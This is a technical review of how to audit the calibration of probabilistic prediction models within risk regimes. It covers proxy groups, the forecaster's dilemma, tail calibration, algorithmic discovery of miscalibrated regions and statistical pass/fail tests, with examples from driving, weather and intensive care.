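Many of these rules need information that the system doesn't record, such as whether a view is blocked. An auditor then has to use a classifier's guess. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, calculate how much this weakens the guarantee. Let g(x) be 1 in the true regime and 0 elsewhere, let ĝ(x) be the estimate, and let err be the share of all cases where they disagree. Then

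|E[g · (f − Y)]| ≤ |E[ĝ · (f − Y)]| + min(err, √(err · MSE)),

where MSE is the model's mean squared error. The extra term limits E[(g − ĝ) · (f − Y)]. It is at most err because f − Y is never larger than 1 in size, and at most √(err · MSE) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The same term applies to the calibration error.

Both sides weight errors by the regime's mass, so the extra term can be too large to be useful for a rare regime. The poor occlusion detector from the boosting example flags 80 percent of wet-occluded manoeuvres and 10 percent of wet ones with a clear view. It misclassifies 2.5 percent of all manoeuvres, and the extra term is about 0.024. In a regime with a mass of 0.05, that allows an average error of 48 percentage points even if the model is perfect on the flagged cases. Guaranteeing an error of at most one percentage point would require a classifier that is wrong on no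 more than one manoeuvre in 2,000.

The actual error is smaller than the bound but can still be dangerous. If the model is calibrated separately on flagged and unflagged wet manoeuvres, it predicts 15.4 percent for the flagged ones and 4.2 percent for the rest. The average forecast for wet-occluded manoeuvres is then 13.1 percent instead of 20 percent. A verifier with a 5 percent limit rejects the flagged ones but approves the fifth of wet-occluded manoeuvres that the detector missed. Out of 10,000 manoeuvres, it approves 100 of these, and 20 of them end in a crash.

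Bharti and colleagues tested their bounds on census data and chest X-rays. They trained classifiers to guess hidden attributes such as race and sex, then multicalibrated a decision tree over the guessed groups. The guaranteed limit on the worst group's calibration error fell from 0.21 to 0.13 for predicting income, from 0.25 to 0.09 for public health insurance and from 0.42 to 0.13 for fluid around the lungs. Two other X-ray models already had an error of only about 0.03 on the guessed groups, but their guaranteed limits were 0.11 and 0.12. Most of each limit came from mistakes about who belonged to which group, which correcting the predictions cannot remove. A group's error on this scale cannot exceed its share of cases, so a limit of 0.13 does not protect a group that makes up less than 13 percent of the data.

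## Can a regime be defined by the harm itself?

Calibration can't be checked by looking only at the cases that ended in harm, even though a safety claim is about preventing harm. Among crashes, the frequency of a crash is always 100 percent, so every forecast below that looks too low, including the correct one. Suppose a model correctly gives 500 wet-occluded manoeuvres a crash risk of 20 percent. About 100 of them end in a crash, and an auditor who looks only at those 100 will conclude that the model understates the risk fivefold.

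In the four-regime driving example, even a model that gives the true probability everywhere assigns an average crash probability of only 9.4 percent to the manoeuvres that crash. To pass a calibration check on those manoeuvres alone, a model must always predict a crash with certainty, which is wrong for 9,755 of every 10,000 manoeuvres. If the auditor checks only the safe manoeuvres, the best model is one that never predicts harm.

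The same bias affects forecasts of quantities. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives the example of a supermarket whose sales forecasts are correct on average for every product. The products that sold nothing on a given day were all overforecast, because expected sales can't be negative. Those with unusually high sales will mostly have been underforecast, because selecting for high sales also selects for good luck. Tichy recommends grouping cases by forecast and comparing each group's average outcome with the forecast, as the definition of calibration does.

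### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) argues that this creates an incentive to always predict a catastrophe. If people examine forecasts only after one happens, that strategy becomes worthwhile and skilled forecasters look incompetent. One of the paper's examples is the trial of Italian scientists for not warning the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six of them of manslaughter in 2012, and Italy's Supreme Court confirmed their acquittal in 2015.

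In their simulation, a signal μ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/3, and the outcome comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 2/3. A perfect forecaster sees μ and issues the correct distribution. An unconditional forecaster always issues the overall distribution, and an extremist issues the perfect forecast shifted up by 2.5. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares each forecast distribution F with the outcome y:

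CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz.

Lower scores are better, and the CRPS is proper, so the true distribution has the lowest expected score.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, only outcomes above 1.64 | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist scores better than the perfect forecaster when only the largest 5 percent of outcomes count. These outcomes average about 2.1, but much of that is unpredictable noise, so the perfect forecasts for them are centred on about 0.7. The extremist's forecasts are centred on 3.2, which is slightly closer to 2.1. If the signal explains most of the variation, the perfect forecaster scores better on the extreme cases too.

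Keeping all cases but giving the harmful ones extra weight produces a milder form of the same bias. If the outcome y has true density g and each score is multiplied by a weight w(y), the forecast with the best expected score has a density proportional to w(y) · g(y). If a harmful event has probability p and each case where it occurs is counted k times, the best forecast is kp/(kp + 1 − p). With k = 10, a true probability of 20 percent becomes a forecast of 71 percent. A developer who adds extra crashes to the training data therefore has to correct the model's probabilities afterwards.

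The remedy is to put the weight on thresholds instead of outcomes. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

∫ w(z) · (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz,

where w(z) might be 1 above 1.64 and 0 below it. This score uses every case, so it penalises a forecaster who predicts extremes that don't occur. It is also proper, and under it the extremist comes last by a wide margin.

Lerch and colleagues found a similar reversal in forecasts of American economic growth from 1985 to 2011. The best of four models, which let its coefficients and volatility change over time, had an average CRPS of 0.292 for the current quarter, compared with 0.330 for a simple baseline. In roughly the 10 percent of quarters with the lowest growth, the baseline appeared slightly better for the current quarter and clearly better four quarters ahead. In quarters of high inflation, all four models appeared to forecast inflation better four quarters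 ahead than for the current quarter. The threshold-weighted score gave rankings similar to those by CRPS over all quarters.

Meteorologists face this problem when they compare AI weather models with physics-based ones. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three AI models and a leading physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physics-based model tended to do better when they scored only the records that occurred, but the AI models generally did better on weighted scores that used all cases. The physics-based model predicts extremes more often, and its errors are mostly false alarms, which don't count when only observed records are scored. The AI models predict too few extremes, and their errors are mostly misses. But one of the weighted scores may favour less extreme forecasts, because it penalises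 a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss when the forecast and outcome are equally far from the threshold. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) scores the information in each forecast rather than its stated value, and its results also mostly favour the AI models.

### Groups known only afterwards

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues make the same point with an example about fairness. An algorithm forecasts the weather for ten winter days a year ahead, giving each day an 80 percent chance of rain in city A and 20 percent in city B. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that the forecasts hurt tourism, because A's sunny days were as sunny as B's but had four times the forecast chance of rain. However, nothing distinguished A's two dry days from its eight wet ones a year ahead. The algorithm was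 calibrated in each city, even though its average forecast across both cities was 32 percent for the dry days and 68 percent for the rainy ones.

This is why regime membership has to be computable before the outcome, from the features, the forecast or both, as in Dawid's rule for test sets.

The information that defines a regime has to be available when the model makes its forecast. Suppose the model forecasts a 20 percent crash risk for each of 500 wet-occluded manoeuvres as the car enters a junction. The driver later brakes hard in 125 of them, and 75 of those end in a crash, as do 25 of the other 375. The forecast matches the crash rate across all 500 manoeuvres, but it looks too low for those with hard braking, where the crash rate is 60 percent. "Hard braking" is a valid regime only for forecasts made after the driver brakes.

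Prediction sets can have guarantees for groups defined by the outcome, such as the toxic comments in Bairaktari and colleagues' experiments, because a set can contain both "toxic" and "not toxic". But if harmful and harmless cases look alike in advance, a single probability can't match the outcomes in both groups.

### What incident data can do

Records of harm can still suggest features to examine in addition to the conditions found by hazard analysis. On their own, though, they can mislead about which conditions are dangerous. In the driving example, dry roads with a clear view are the safest regime, but they are so common that they account for 29 percent of crashes, more than any regime except wet-occluded.

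*A Review of Data Analytic Applications in Road Traffic Safety* stresses that researchers must compare the conditions in which crashes occur with those in which they don't. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the presidential commission on the accident published two plots of heat damage to O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets, against temperature. The first includes only flights with damage. The second adds the flights without any, which are needed to tell whether damage was more likely in the cold.

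Epidemiologists often use a case-control design, which compares a sample of people with a disease to a sample of people without it. An auditor could compare all 245 crashes in the driving example with 245 randomly chosen safe manoeuvres. About 100 of the crashes but only 10 of the safe manoeuvres would be wet-occluded, which suggests that wet-occluded manoeuvres are a dangerous regime.

The auditor can't use the sample directly to check calibration, because 100 of its 110 wet-occluded manoeuvres are crashes. But if the auditor knows that there were 9,755 safe manoeuvres in total, each safe manoeuvre in the sample can count for about 40. The 10 safe wet-occluded manoeuvres then represent about 400, so the estimated risk is about 100/500, or 20 percent, which the auditor can compare with the forecast.

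An auditor can't use the same crashes both to find a feature and to confirm that it matters, because a search through many features will find some that are common among those crashes by chance. The auditor has to define the regime first and then test the model on fresh cases from it, both with and without harm.

### Calibration in the tail

When the outcome is a quantity, such as rainfall or impact speed, an auditor may want to know whether the model is reliable for extreme values. Weighted scores are of limited help here. Lerch and colleagues show that if no outcome in the sample exceeds the threshold for extreme values, a score that counts only the region above it will be best for whichever forecaster gives that region the least probability.

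More data doesn't fully solve the problem. Brehmer and Strokorb proved in 2019 that for any proper score, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. For example, mixing one part in a million of a heavy-tailed distribution into a correct forecast barely changes its expected score but can greatly increase the probability of the most extreme outcomes.

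Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, propose checking the tail directly, in two parts. The first part concerns how often the outcome exceeds a high threshold t. The average forecast probability of this event should match its frequency, so that the occurrence ratio is close to 1:

P(Y > t) / E[1 − F(t)] ≈ 1.

A ratio above 1 means that extremes occur more often than forecast. The second part concerns their severity. The forecast distribution beyond the threshold is

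F_t(y) = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)), for y ≥ t.

Among outcomes above t, the values F_t(Y) should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, like ordinary PIT values. The formal definition requires both parts to hold in the limit as t approaches the largest possible outcome. In practice, analysts check several high thresholds.

The severity check uses only extreme outcomes, but it restricts the forecast to the same range, so it avoids the forecaster's dilemma and a perfect forecast passes. The severity check isn't sufficient alone, because a forecaster could halve the probability of every outcome beyond t without changing F_t. The occurrence check uses all cases and would expose this error, as well as a forecaster who always predicts disaster.

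A forecast can be calibrated in the ordinary sense and still fail both parts. In an example adapted from Allen and colleagues, the overnight rise in a river, Y, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 metre. A forecaster picks at random between two uniform distributions, one from −1 to 1 and the other from 0 to 2. The PIT value is (Y + 1)/2 in the first case and Y/2 in the second, so PIT values are spread evenly overall. The true chance of a rise above 0.9 metres is 10 percent, but the two forecasts give 5 and 55 percent, an average of 30. The severity check fails too, because the second forecast allows rises of up to 2 metres.

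Real forecasts can err in the more dangerous direction. Allen and colleagues studied one-day rainfall forecasts at 112 stations in central Europe, corrected with either a logistic distribution or a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, which can have a heavier tail. Both corrections greatly improved ordinary calibration, but the logistic forecasts had tails that were too light. Their average CRPS was still about 1 percent better than that of the GEV forecasts, so choosing by that score would have favoured the forecasts that were unreliable for heavy rain. The GEV forecasts were much better calibrated in the tail, although a statistical test still rejected the calibration of their severity at the lowest threshold, 5 millimetres.

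Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, checked forecasts of record-breaking heat in 2022, using thresholds fixed from earlier data. Records occurred 48 percent more often than a leading physics-based ensemble had forecast three days ahead, and 3 to 6 percent less often than two AI ensembles had forecast. *Beyond the record* (2026) also finds that probabilistic AI forecasts outperform physics-based ones for events that exceed local records, for most of the variables and lead times it examines.

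### Training for tail calibration

Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues studied three-day forecasts of wind speed at 124 UK weather stations in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025). They trained a simple statistical model, a neural network that outputs the parameters of a fixed type of distribution, and a generative network that outputs samples. When trained with the CRPS as the loss, all three were fairly well calibrated overall but unreliable for winds above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the fastest 2.5 percent.

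They trained each type of network 100 times, varying only the randomness in training. The average CRPS and overall calibration hardly changed between runs, but tail calibration varied widely. For the first type of network, it ranged from reasonable to very poor. Choosing such a model by its average score therefore leaves its tail calibration largely to chance.

They then tried adding one of two terms to the loss. One was the threshold-weighted CRPS. The other was a direct penalty for tail miscalibration:

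∫₀¹ |O · q(u) − u| du,

where O is the occurrence ratio and q(u) is the value below which a share u of the severity values F_t(Y) fall. If both parts of tail calibration hold, then O = 1 and q(u) = u, so the penalty is zero. The table shows how miscalibration on new data changed at one setting of the added term's weight. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Model | Direct penalty: tail | Direct penalty: overall | Weighted CRPS: tail | Weighted CRPS: overall |
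|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model | −65% | +187% | −45% | +14% |
| Network with fixed distribution | −2% | +16% | −49% | −10% |
| Generative network | −57% | +42% | −49% | −1% |

The 187 percent increase started from a low level and was smaller in absolute terms than the improvement in the tail. But the direct penalty also made that model's average CRPS about 5 percent worse. Adding the weighted CRPS reduced tail miscalibration by nearly half for all three models and worsened the average CRPS by at most 0.15 percent, so it was the more dependable choice here. A penalty on severity alone made the severity values more even but made every other measure much worse.

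### Extreme outcomes and dangerous regimes

A tail is a set of outcomes and a regime is a set of inputs, and a model can be calibrated for one and not the other. Allen and colleagues cite the climatological forecaster, whose predicted tail is correct over all cases but wrong once an auditor accounts for the inputs.

Suppose a car's overshoot when braking follows an exponential distribution, with a mean of 1 metre on dry roads and 3 metres on wet ones. Half of all stops are on each surface, and the model always forecasts an equal mixture of the two distributions. It gives a 6.9 percent chance of overshooting by more than 6 metres, which is correct over all stops, and its severity forecast is correct too. But the true chance is 13.5 percent on wet roads and 0.2 percent on dry ones.

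The opposite failure is also possible. If the river forecaster uses the same two distributions for many similar rivers, each river's PIT values are evenly spread, but the tail is wrong for every river. Allen and colleagues prove that auto-calibration, the stricter standard for whole distributions, prevents this.

To check tails and regimes together, an auditor can divide the cases by their features and apply both parts of the tail check to each group. Since exceeding t is a yes/no event, the occurrence part becomes

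E[1[X in S] · (1 − F(t) − 1[Y > t])] = 0, for every regime S.

This is multiaccuracy for the forecast probability of exceeding t, and the multicalibration algorithm can correct that probability like any other. The severity part needs enough extreme outcomes within each regime. If 5 percent of stops are on wet roads with a blocked view, and 1 percent of those exceed t, then 10,000 recorded stops contain only about five such outcomes.

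## Can an algorithm find miscalibrated regimes that nobody listed?

Algorithms can find some of them, provided that the recorded features separate the regime from other cases and the data contain enough outcomes from it. The task is to find a set S of similar cases where the model errs in one direction, so that the average residual

E[Y − f(X) | X in S]

is far from zero. A positive value means that the model understates the risk. The weak agnostic learners in multicalibration also search for violations, but they only have to return something that improves the predictions. An auditor needs to know where the model is wrong, by how much, and whether the finding could be due to chance.

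### Miscalibration and error

Most tools for finding a model's weak spots look for high error rather than miscalibration. They search for "slices", which are groups of similar cases. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), for example, requires a slice's average loss to exceed the average over all cases by a set amount.

Even a perfect probabilistic model has a high loss where outcomes are uncertain. If harm has probability p and the model predicts p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p). In the four-regime driving example, a model that gives the true probabilities has a squared error of 0.16 on wet roads with a blocked view and 0.022 overall. A search for high error would report that regime, although the model's probabilities there are correct.

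Such a search can also miss serious miscalibration. Suppose the model predicts a 0.1 percent risk on dry roads with a clear view, where the true risk is 1 percent. It understates the risk tenfold, but its squared error there is 0.010, less than half the average.

### What people conclude from slices

Slice discovery has a longer record of testing. In *DOMINO*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) group inputs with similar content and similar errors, then generate a description of each group. They tested the method on 1,235 combinations of model and dataset with known weak slices, drawn from photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings. It found 36 percent of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

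Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether slices lead people to correct conclusions. Fifteen computer science students looked at sets of 20 photographs and described the kind of image on which an object detector did badly. The sets came from Domino, another algorithm called PlaneSpot, or a random draw of the detector's mistakes. The researchers then gathered images that matched each description and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on them was at least 20 points lower than on images of that object in general.

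Among the 136 descriptions they could check, the share that were correct was 73 percent for Domino, 49 percent for PlaneSpot and 35 percent for random mistakes. Only the difference between Domino and random mistakes was statistically significant. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images were no more likely to be correct (60 percent, compared with 61 percent for the two algorithms overall). For three-quarters of the algorithms' slices, at least one of the three people who saw the slice described a different group from the others.

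Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms collect the failures from a group the model handles well overall. This resembles the forecaster's dilemma. Domino uses the true label as well as the image to assign cases to slices, so its slices aren't valid regimes for a calibration check.

Newer tools are designed to help people check their conclusions. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) describes one that gathers all the cases matching a description, not only the failures. With *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), experts can describe a suspected weakness in words and see how an object detector performs on matching images. But it is unclear whether people now draw better conclusions. *HiBug2* (2025) reports that the field has no standard evaluation, and *CB-SLICE* (2026) scores its slices by how well they match known ones.

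### A map of signed errors

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, search for miscalibration directly. They estimate the average residual at each input, δ(x) = E[Y − f(X) | X = x], which they call a miscalibration field. A single residual is very noisy, so they average over similar cases:

1. Compute the residual rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ) for every training case.
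2. Train a neural network to place the cases in a new space, where cases with similar calibration errors lie close together.
3. Estimate the field at x as a weighted average of the training residuals, δ̂(x) = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) rᵢ / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where the weight K falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance in the new space grows.
4. On held-out data, measure calibration separately where δ̂ is above 0.05 and where it is below −0.05.

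The network is trained to maximise the average of δ̂(xᵢ)². Overestimates and underestimates in the same neighbourhood cancel and lower this average, so the network learns to separate them. It could also raise the average without finding a miscalibrated regime, by moving every case far from all the others so that δ̂ equals the case's own residual. To prevent this, training adds a penalty when the weights around a case add up to less than 20.

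In a simulation with 10,000 cases, the model's predictions were too high in one cluster, too low in another and correct in a third. The model looked almost calibrated when all cases were pooled. The estimated field had a correlation of 0.95 with the true field.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then studied 12 language models on four benchmarks. On three, the models answered multiple-choice questions, and the forecast was the probability that the chosen answer was right. On the fourth, the models predicted which of two replies a person had preferred. In 18 of the 48 pairs of model and benchmark, the calibration error in the worse of the two regions was at least 6 percentage points higher than the error over all cases. That region contained 41 percent of the test cases on average.

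The researchers found a region with above-average calibration error in 80 percent of combinations when they averaged residuals in the learned space, compared with 58 percent when they used the language models' original representations. They also used the field to correct the forecasts, which reduced calibration error in both kinds of region. Isotonic regression and another standard recalibration method improved calibration overall but were less consistent within the regions.

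These are broad regions, and the method may do less well on rare hazards. The penalty applies to any neighbourhood with fewer than 20 of the 1,024 cases in a training batch, or about 2 percent, which discourages the network from isolating smaller regimes.

### The worst of many regimes

The more regimes an algorithm searches, the more miscalibrated the worst one will look by chance. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 10 percent risk in each of 1,000 separate regimes, and the data contain 100 cases from each. The expected number of harms is 10 per regime, but there is an 86 percent chance that at least one regime has 20 or more. An auditor who reports only that regime will conclude that the model understates its risk by at least half. In 100 fresh cases from the same regime, the expected number of harms is still 10.

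The auditor can search one sample and test the most suspicious regimes on another, or require stronger evidence before flagging any regime. The table shows how many harms in 100 cases are needed to flag a regime while keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5 percent. The last column gives the chance of detecting a regime whose true risk is 20 percent, if it is among those tested.

| Regimes tested | Harms needed | Chance of detection |
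|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 87% |
| 10 | 19 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 24 | 19% |

Testing fewer regimes makes detection more likely, but the first sample has to be large enough to pick the right ones.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar keep their test data separate and check how large a gap their method finds when there is nothing to learn. For six combinations, they shuffled the training and validation outcomes 20 times and repeated the whole search. The real gap was larger than the shuffled one in all six. For Qwen3-8B on the preference data, the real gap was 13.5 points and the shuffled one was 6.3.

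Shuffling also breaks the link between outcomes and forecasts, so forecasts above the base rate become too high on average and forecasts below it too low. The search can find this pattern, so part of the 6.3 points may come from it rather than from chance.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem in *Is this model reliable for everyone?* by simulating outcomes from the model's own probabilities. They test whether any subgroup is badly calibrated. They train several models to predict the residuals on part of the data, then sort the remaining cases from the largest predicted residual to the smallest. They add up the actual residuals in this order, weighted by the predicted ones. The total rises through any subgroup whose risk the model underestimates, and they compare its peak with the peaks from the simulated outcomes. With a single split, the test controls the false alarm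 rate at any sample size.

In an audit of a model that predicts deaths, their procedure had more than twice the power of existing tests. They recommend using just enough data to learn the residuals reasonably well and keeping the rest for the test. Each extra residual model reduces power only slightly, because power depends on the number of models only through its logarithm. The impossibility theorems still apply, so passing the test doesn't prove that the model is calibrated everywhere.

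### Pockets learned on one sample and tested on another

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, build the split into the whole audit. They reserve 40 percent of the data for training prediction models, 30 percent for discovery and 30 percent for the audit. If the data come from many hospitals, they can assign each hospital to only one part. The audit then works as follows:

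1. On the discovery data, train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the outcome. Two cases are similar if many trees put them in the same leaf.
2. Link each case to its most similar neighbours and divide the resulting network into closely connected groups, called pockets.
3. Form a second set of pockets by clustering cases on their features, weighted by how strongly each feature predicts the outcome in a linear model.
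4. Freeze the rules for membership, assign the audit cases to pockets, and compare the average prediction with the average outcome in each.
5. Calculate confidence intervals that should hold for all the tested pockets at once, and flag every pocket where the interval for the error excludes zero.

The method learns pockets from the outcome rather than from any model's errors, so auditors can use the same pockets to compare several models. It can therefore miss errors that depend on a feature unrelated to the outcome. For example, a driving model might misjudge the risk whenever the car ahead is white, even though colour has no effect on crashes.

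Simulations with planted errors confirm both the method's strength and its weakness. Modenesi and colleagues compared their pockets with other ways of grouping the cases, using the same statistical test for each. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on how well the flagged cases matched the affected ones. At the smaller of two error sizes, their method beat every alternative in 12 of 15 scenarios. In one where opposite errors cancelled overall, it scored 0.62 and the best alternative scored 0.22. When the planted error depended on an irrelevant feature, a grouping learned from the model's own residuals did better, scoring 0.75 against 0.43 in one scenario. At the larger error size, their method won only 8 of the 15.

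In the main simulations, when the cases were independent and no error had been planted, the method raised a false alarm in 3 to 5 percent of runs, close to the 5 percent target. The rate rose to 9 percent when the cases came from 150 groups with correlated outcomes.

One application used synthetic records based on patients in an American care-management programme. Modenesi and colleagues converted the programme's risk score into a prediction of the number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was 1.35 and the actual average was 1.36. But the predictions were on average 0.78 conditions too low in one pocket, which contained a third of the records, and too high in the other four pockets from the forest.

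They also audited APACHE IVa, a score that predicts deaths in intensive care:

| Pocket | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All stays | 11.0% | 8.1% |
| Low risk (half of stays) | 5.4% | 2.4% |
| Moderate risk | 5.7% | 5.4% |
| Mostly ventilated | 21.2% | 16.9% |

The method flagged the low-risk and ventilated pockets. It could not test a fourth pocket, of neurological patients, because more than 20 percent of that pocket's stays came from one hospital. Modenesi and colleagues call these results exploratory because they added the analysis after they saw the audit outcomes. The finding for ventilated patients does not hold at the stricter threshold that their simulations suggest for correlated data.

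### Bounds and flags for many regimes at once

An auditor who fixes the family of regimes in advance can search and test on the same data. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate error bounds that hold for every group in the family at once, so the auditor can search all the groups and report the bound for the worst one. The method uses the bootstrap, which imitates fresh samples by repeatedly drawing from the data with replacement. For each new sample, it measures how far each group's average error moves from its original value, multiplies that change by roughly the square root of the group's share of cases, and keeps only the largest result across groups.

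If t is the 95th percentile of the recorded values, a group G with share P(G) gets a margin of about t/√P(G). A group with 1 percent of the cases therefore has a margin ten times as wide as the whole population's. The margin widens even faster as the share falls below a minimum that the auditor chooses.

Cherian and Candès applied this to 90 percent prediction intervals on simulated data with one feature that ranged from 0 to 5. They considered 1,275 overlapping ranges of the feature. With 95 percent confidence, coverage was at least 80.2 percent on every range of length 1 and at least 83.0 percent on every range of length 2.

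The method also works for some infinite families, provided their VC dimension is finite. But its guarantee is exact only for large samples. In simulations with a 90 percent target, all the bounds held in 82 to 84 percent of trials with 100 cases and in 88 to 91 percent of trials with 1,600.

Bounds like these can certify that a model performs well enough in a group. Cherian and Candès use a looser standard for flagging groups where it performs badly. They control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are wrong. They reason that a false flag does less damage than a false certificate. In a safety audit, a false flag might lead to an unnecessary investigation, while a false certificate might lead to the approval of a dangerous car.

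To keep the false discovery rate below 10 percent among 1,000 regimes, the auditor computes each regime's p-value, the probability of a result at least as bad if the model's error were within tolerance. The auditor then finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.1 × k/1,000, and flags the k regimes with the smallest p-values. If 50 regimes have p-values below 0.005, the auditor can flag all 50. Limiting the chance of even one false alarm to 5 percent by testing each regime separately would require p-values below 0.00005.

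Cherian and Candès audit multicalibration by crossing every group with every predicted value and using Y − f(X) as the error. To flag groups in an infinite family, they recommend splitting the data. The auditor can fit a regression tree to one part, treat each leaf as a group, and test those groups on the other part.

### What a search can miss

A search can't separate cases that look the same in the data it uses. An algorithm that searches the camera images from the opaque-bottle experiment can't find the regime "full bottle", however many spills the data contain. It could find that regime with the touch sensor's readings, even if the audited model never used them.

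The search also needs enough outcomes from the regime, and rules that protect against false alarms can exclude the most dangerous cases. Modenesi and colleagues test a pocket for a yes/no outcome only if it has at least 100 audit cases and the model predicts at least 10 events among them. They count predicted rather than observed events so that the outcomes can't influence which pockets they test.

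Suppose an auditor has records of 10,000 manoeuvres from the driving example, and the model gives each one a 2.45 percent crash risk. About 150 of them take place on wet roads with a blocked view. About 30 of these end in a crash, but the model predicts fewer than four, which is too few for the auditor to test them as a separate pocket. To meet the rule, the auditor would need about 27,000 manoeuvres in total. The more a model understates the risk in a regime, the more data the auditor needs. The audit still lists the pockets it couldn't test, so an engineer can examine them by hand.

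States that never occur in the data have no residuals. The formula for the miscalibration field still gives a number for such a state, by averaging the residuals of the closest cases. If the weights around a case add up to very little, the estimate is unreliable. The pocket method leaves a case unassigned if the case resembles no pocket. An engineer could run a new policy in simulation and count the unassigned cases. A high count would suggest that the policy visits states the audit didn't cover.

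### Listed and discovered regimes as evidence

Engineers can make a specific claim about a listed regime before they see any outcomes, such as "on wet roads with a blocked view, the predicted risk is within two percentage points of the true risk". They can use the whole audit sample to check the claim, and collect more cases from that regime if the sample is too small. However, the list will omit any regime that the hazard analysis missed.

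If an auditor confirms a discovered regime on fresh data, the evidence that the model is wrong there is just as good as for a regime that someone listed in advance. Engineers can add the regime to the audit class, but they should keep the algorithm's exact rule for membership. Johnson and colleagues found that a person's description of the same cases may refer to a group that the model handles well.

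When a search finds nothing, the model may be well calibrated or the search may be too weak. Engineers can measure the search's sensitivity by planting an error of known size in a realistic regime and checking whether the search finds it. Modenesi and colleagues did this with intensive-care records and simulated outcomes, planting a 10-point error for one demographic group among ventilated patients. When the discovery and audit data came from different hospitals, no method scored above 0.29 out of 1, mostly because the affected patients were in subgroups too small to test. Finding no error in such an audit would be weak evidence that the model is well calibrated.

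Simultaneous bounds are more informative because they put an upper limit on the error in every regime of the family, even if the auditor flags none. For rare regimes, though, the limit may be too loose to support a safety claim.

Correcting the model in one discovered regime doesn't guarantee that it is calibrated in others. Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (*Clustered Calibration*, 2025) group cases by the model's internal representations and recalibrate each group separately. This matched or improved on standard recalibration in their tests, but they don't claim that the result is multicalibrated. Modenesi and colleagues say that auditors must evaluate any repair on data they didn't use to find the problem, so each round of search and correction requires new cases from the regime.

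## How is calibration within a regime tested?

A calibration test compares forecasts with outcomes in a regime and returns a pass or a fail. The same data can pass one reasonable test and fail another, so engineers should choose the regime, the test and the pass mark before they see the outcomes. Valentin divides the design of a test into four choices: the form of the forecasts, the measure of mismatch, how much mismatch counts as a failure, and the statistical procedure for deciding between pass and fail.

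### From forecasts to a verdict

The simplest test counts how many outcomes fall outside their prediction intervals. Suppose a world model issues 90 percent intervals for 100 independent manoeuvres. If the intervals have the right coverage, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 10. The chance of 17 or more misses is about 2 percent, as is the chance of 4 or fewer. A test that fails the model in either case will wrongly fail a model with the right coverage about 4 percent of the time.

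If an auditor ran independent tests at ten coverage levels, each with a 5 percent false alarm rate, a perfect model would fail at least one of them 40 percent of the time. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the permitted rate by the number of tests. Any outcome inside the 80 percent interval is also inside the 90 percent interval, so the counts are closely related and the correction is stricter than necessary here.

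Valentin replaces the separate counts with one test on the PIT values, which should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each PIT value U is first folded around its midpoint:

V = |2U − 1|.

An outcome lies inside the central interval of level λ exactly when V ≤ λ, so the share of V values up to λ is the observed coverage, Ĉ(λ). The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test looks at the largest gap between observed and intended coverage. With N cases and a false alarm rate of α, the model passes if

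|Ĉ(λ) − λ| ≤ √(ln(2/α)/(2N)), for every λ between 0 and 1.

For a year of daily forecasts and α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.071.

### Two changes for safety

Intervals that are too wide make a planner overcautious, but intervals that are too narrow can cause harm. Valentin's first change is therefore to reject only overconfidence. The model passes if

Ĉ(λ) ≥ λ − √(ln(1/α)/(2N)), for every λ.

With 365 cases, the threshold is now 0.064.

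The second change allows for small errors. No model is perfect, and with enough data an exact test rejects even a harmless flaw. A model that understates every standard deviation by 0.1 percent would probably fail a test of its variance after a few million cases. Engineers can therefore state a tolerance ε_tol, typically between 0.01 and 0.05, and pass the model if

Ĉ(λ) ≥ λ − √(ln(1/α)/(2N)) − ε_tol, for every λ.

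Both changes make the test easier to pass. With 365 cases and a tolerance of 0.02, a model can pass even if its 90 percent intervals contain only 82 percent of outcomes. Valentin calls this an equivalence test, but in biostatistics an equivalence test assumes the difference is too large unless the data show otherwise. If passing required showing that coverage was within 0.02 of the target at every level, a perfectly calibrated model would need about 15,000 cases for a 95 percent chance of passing.

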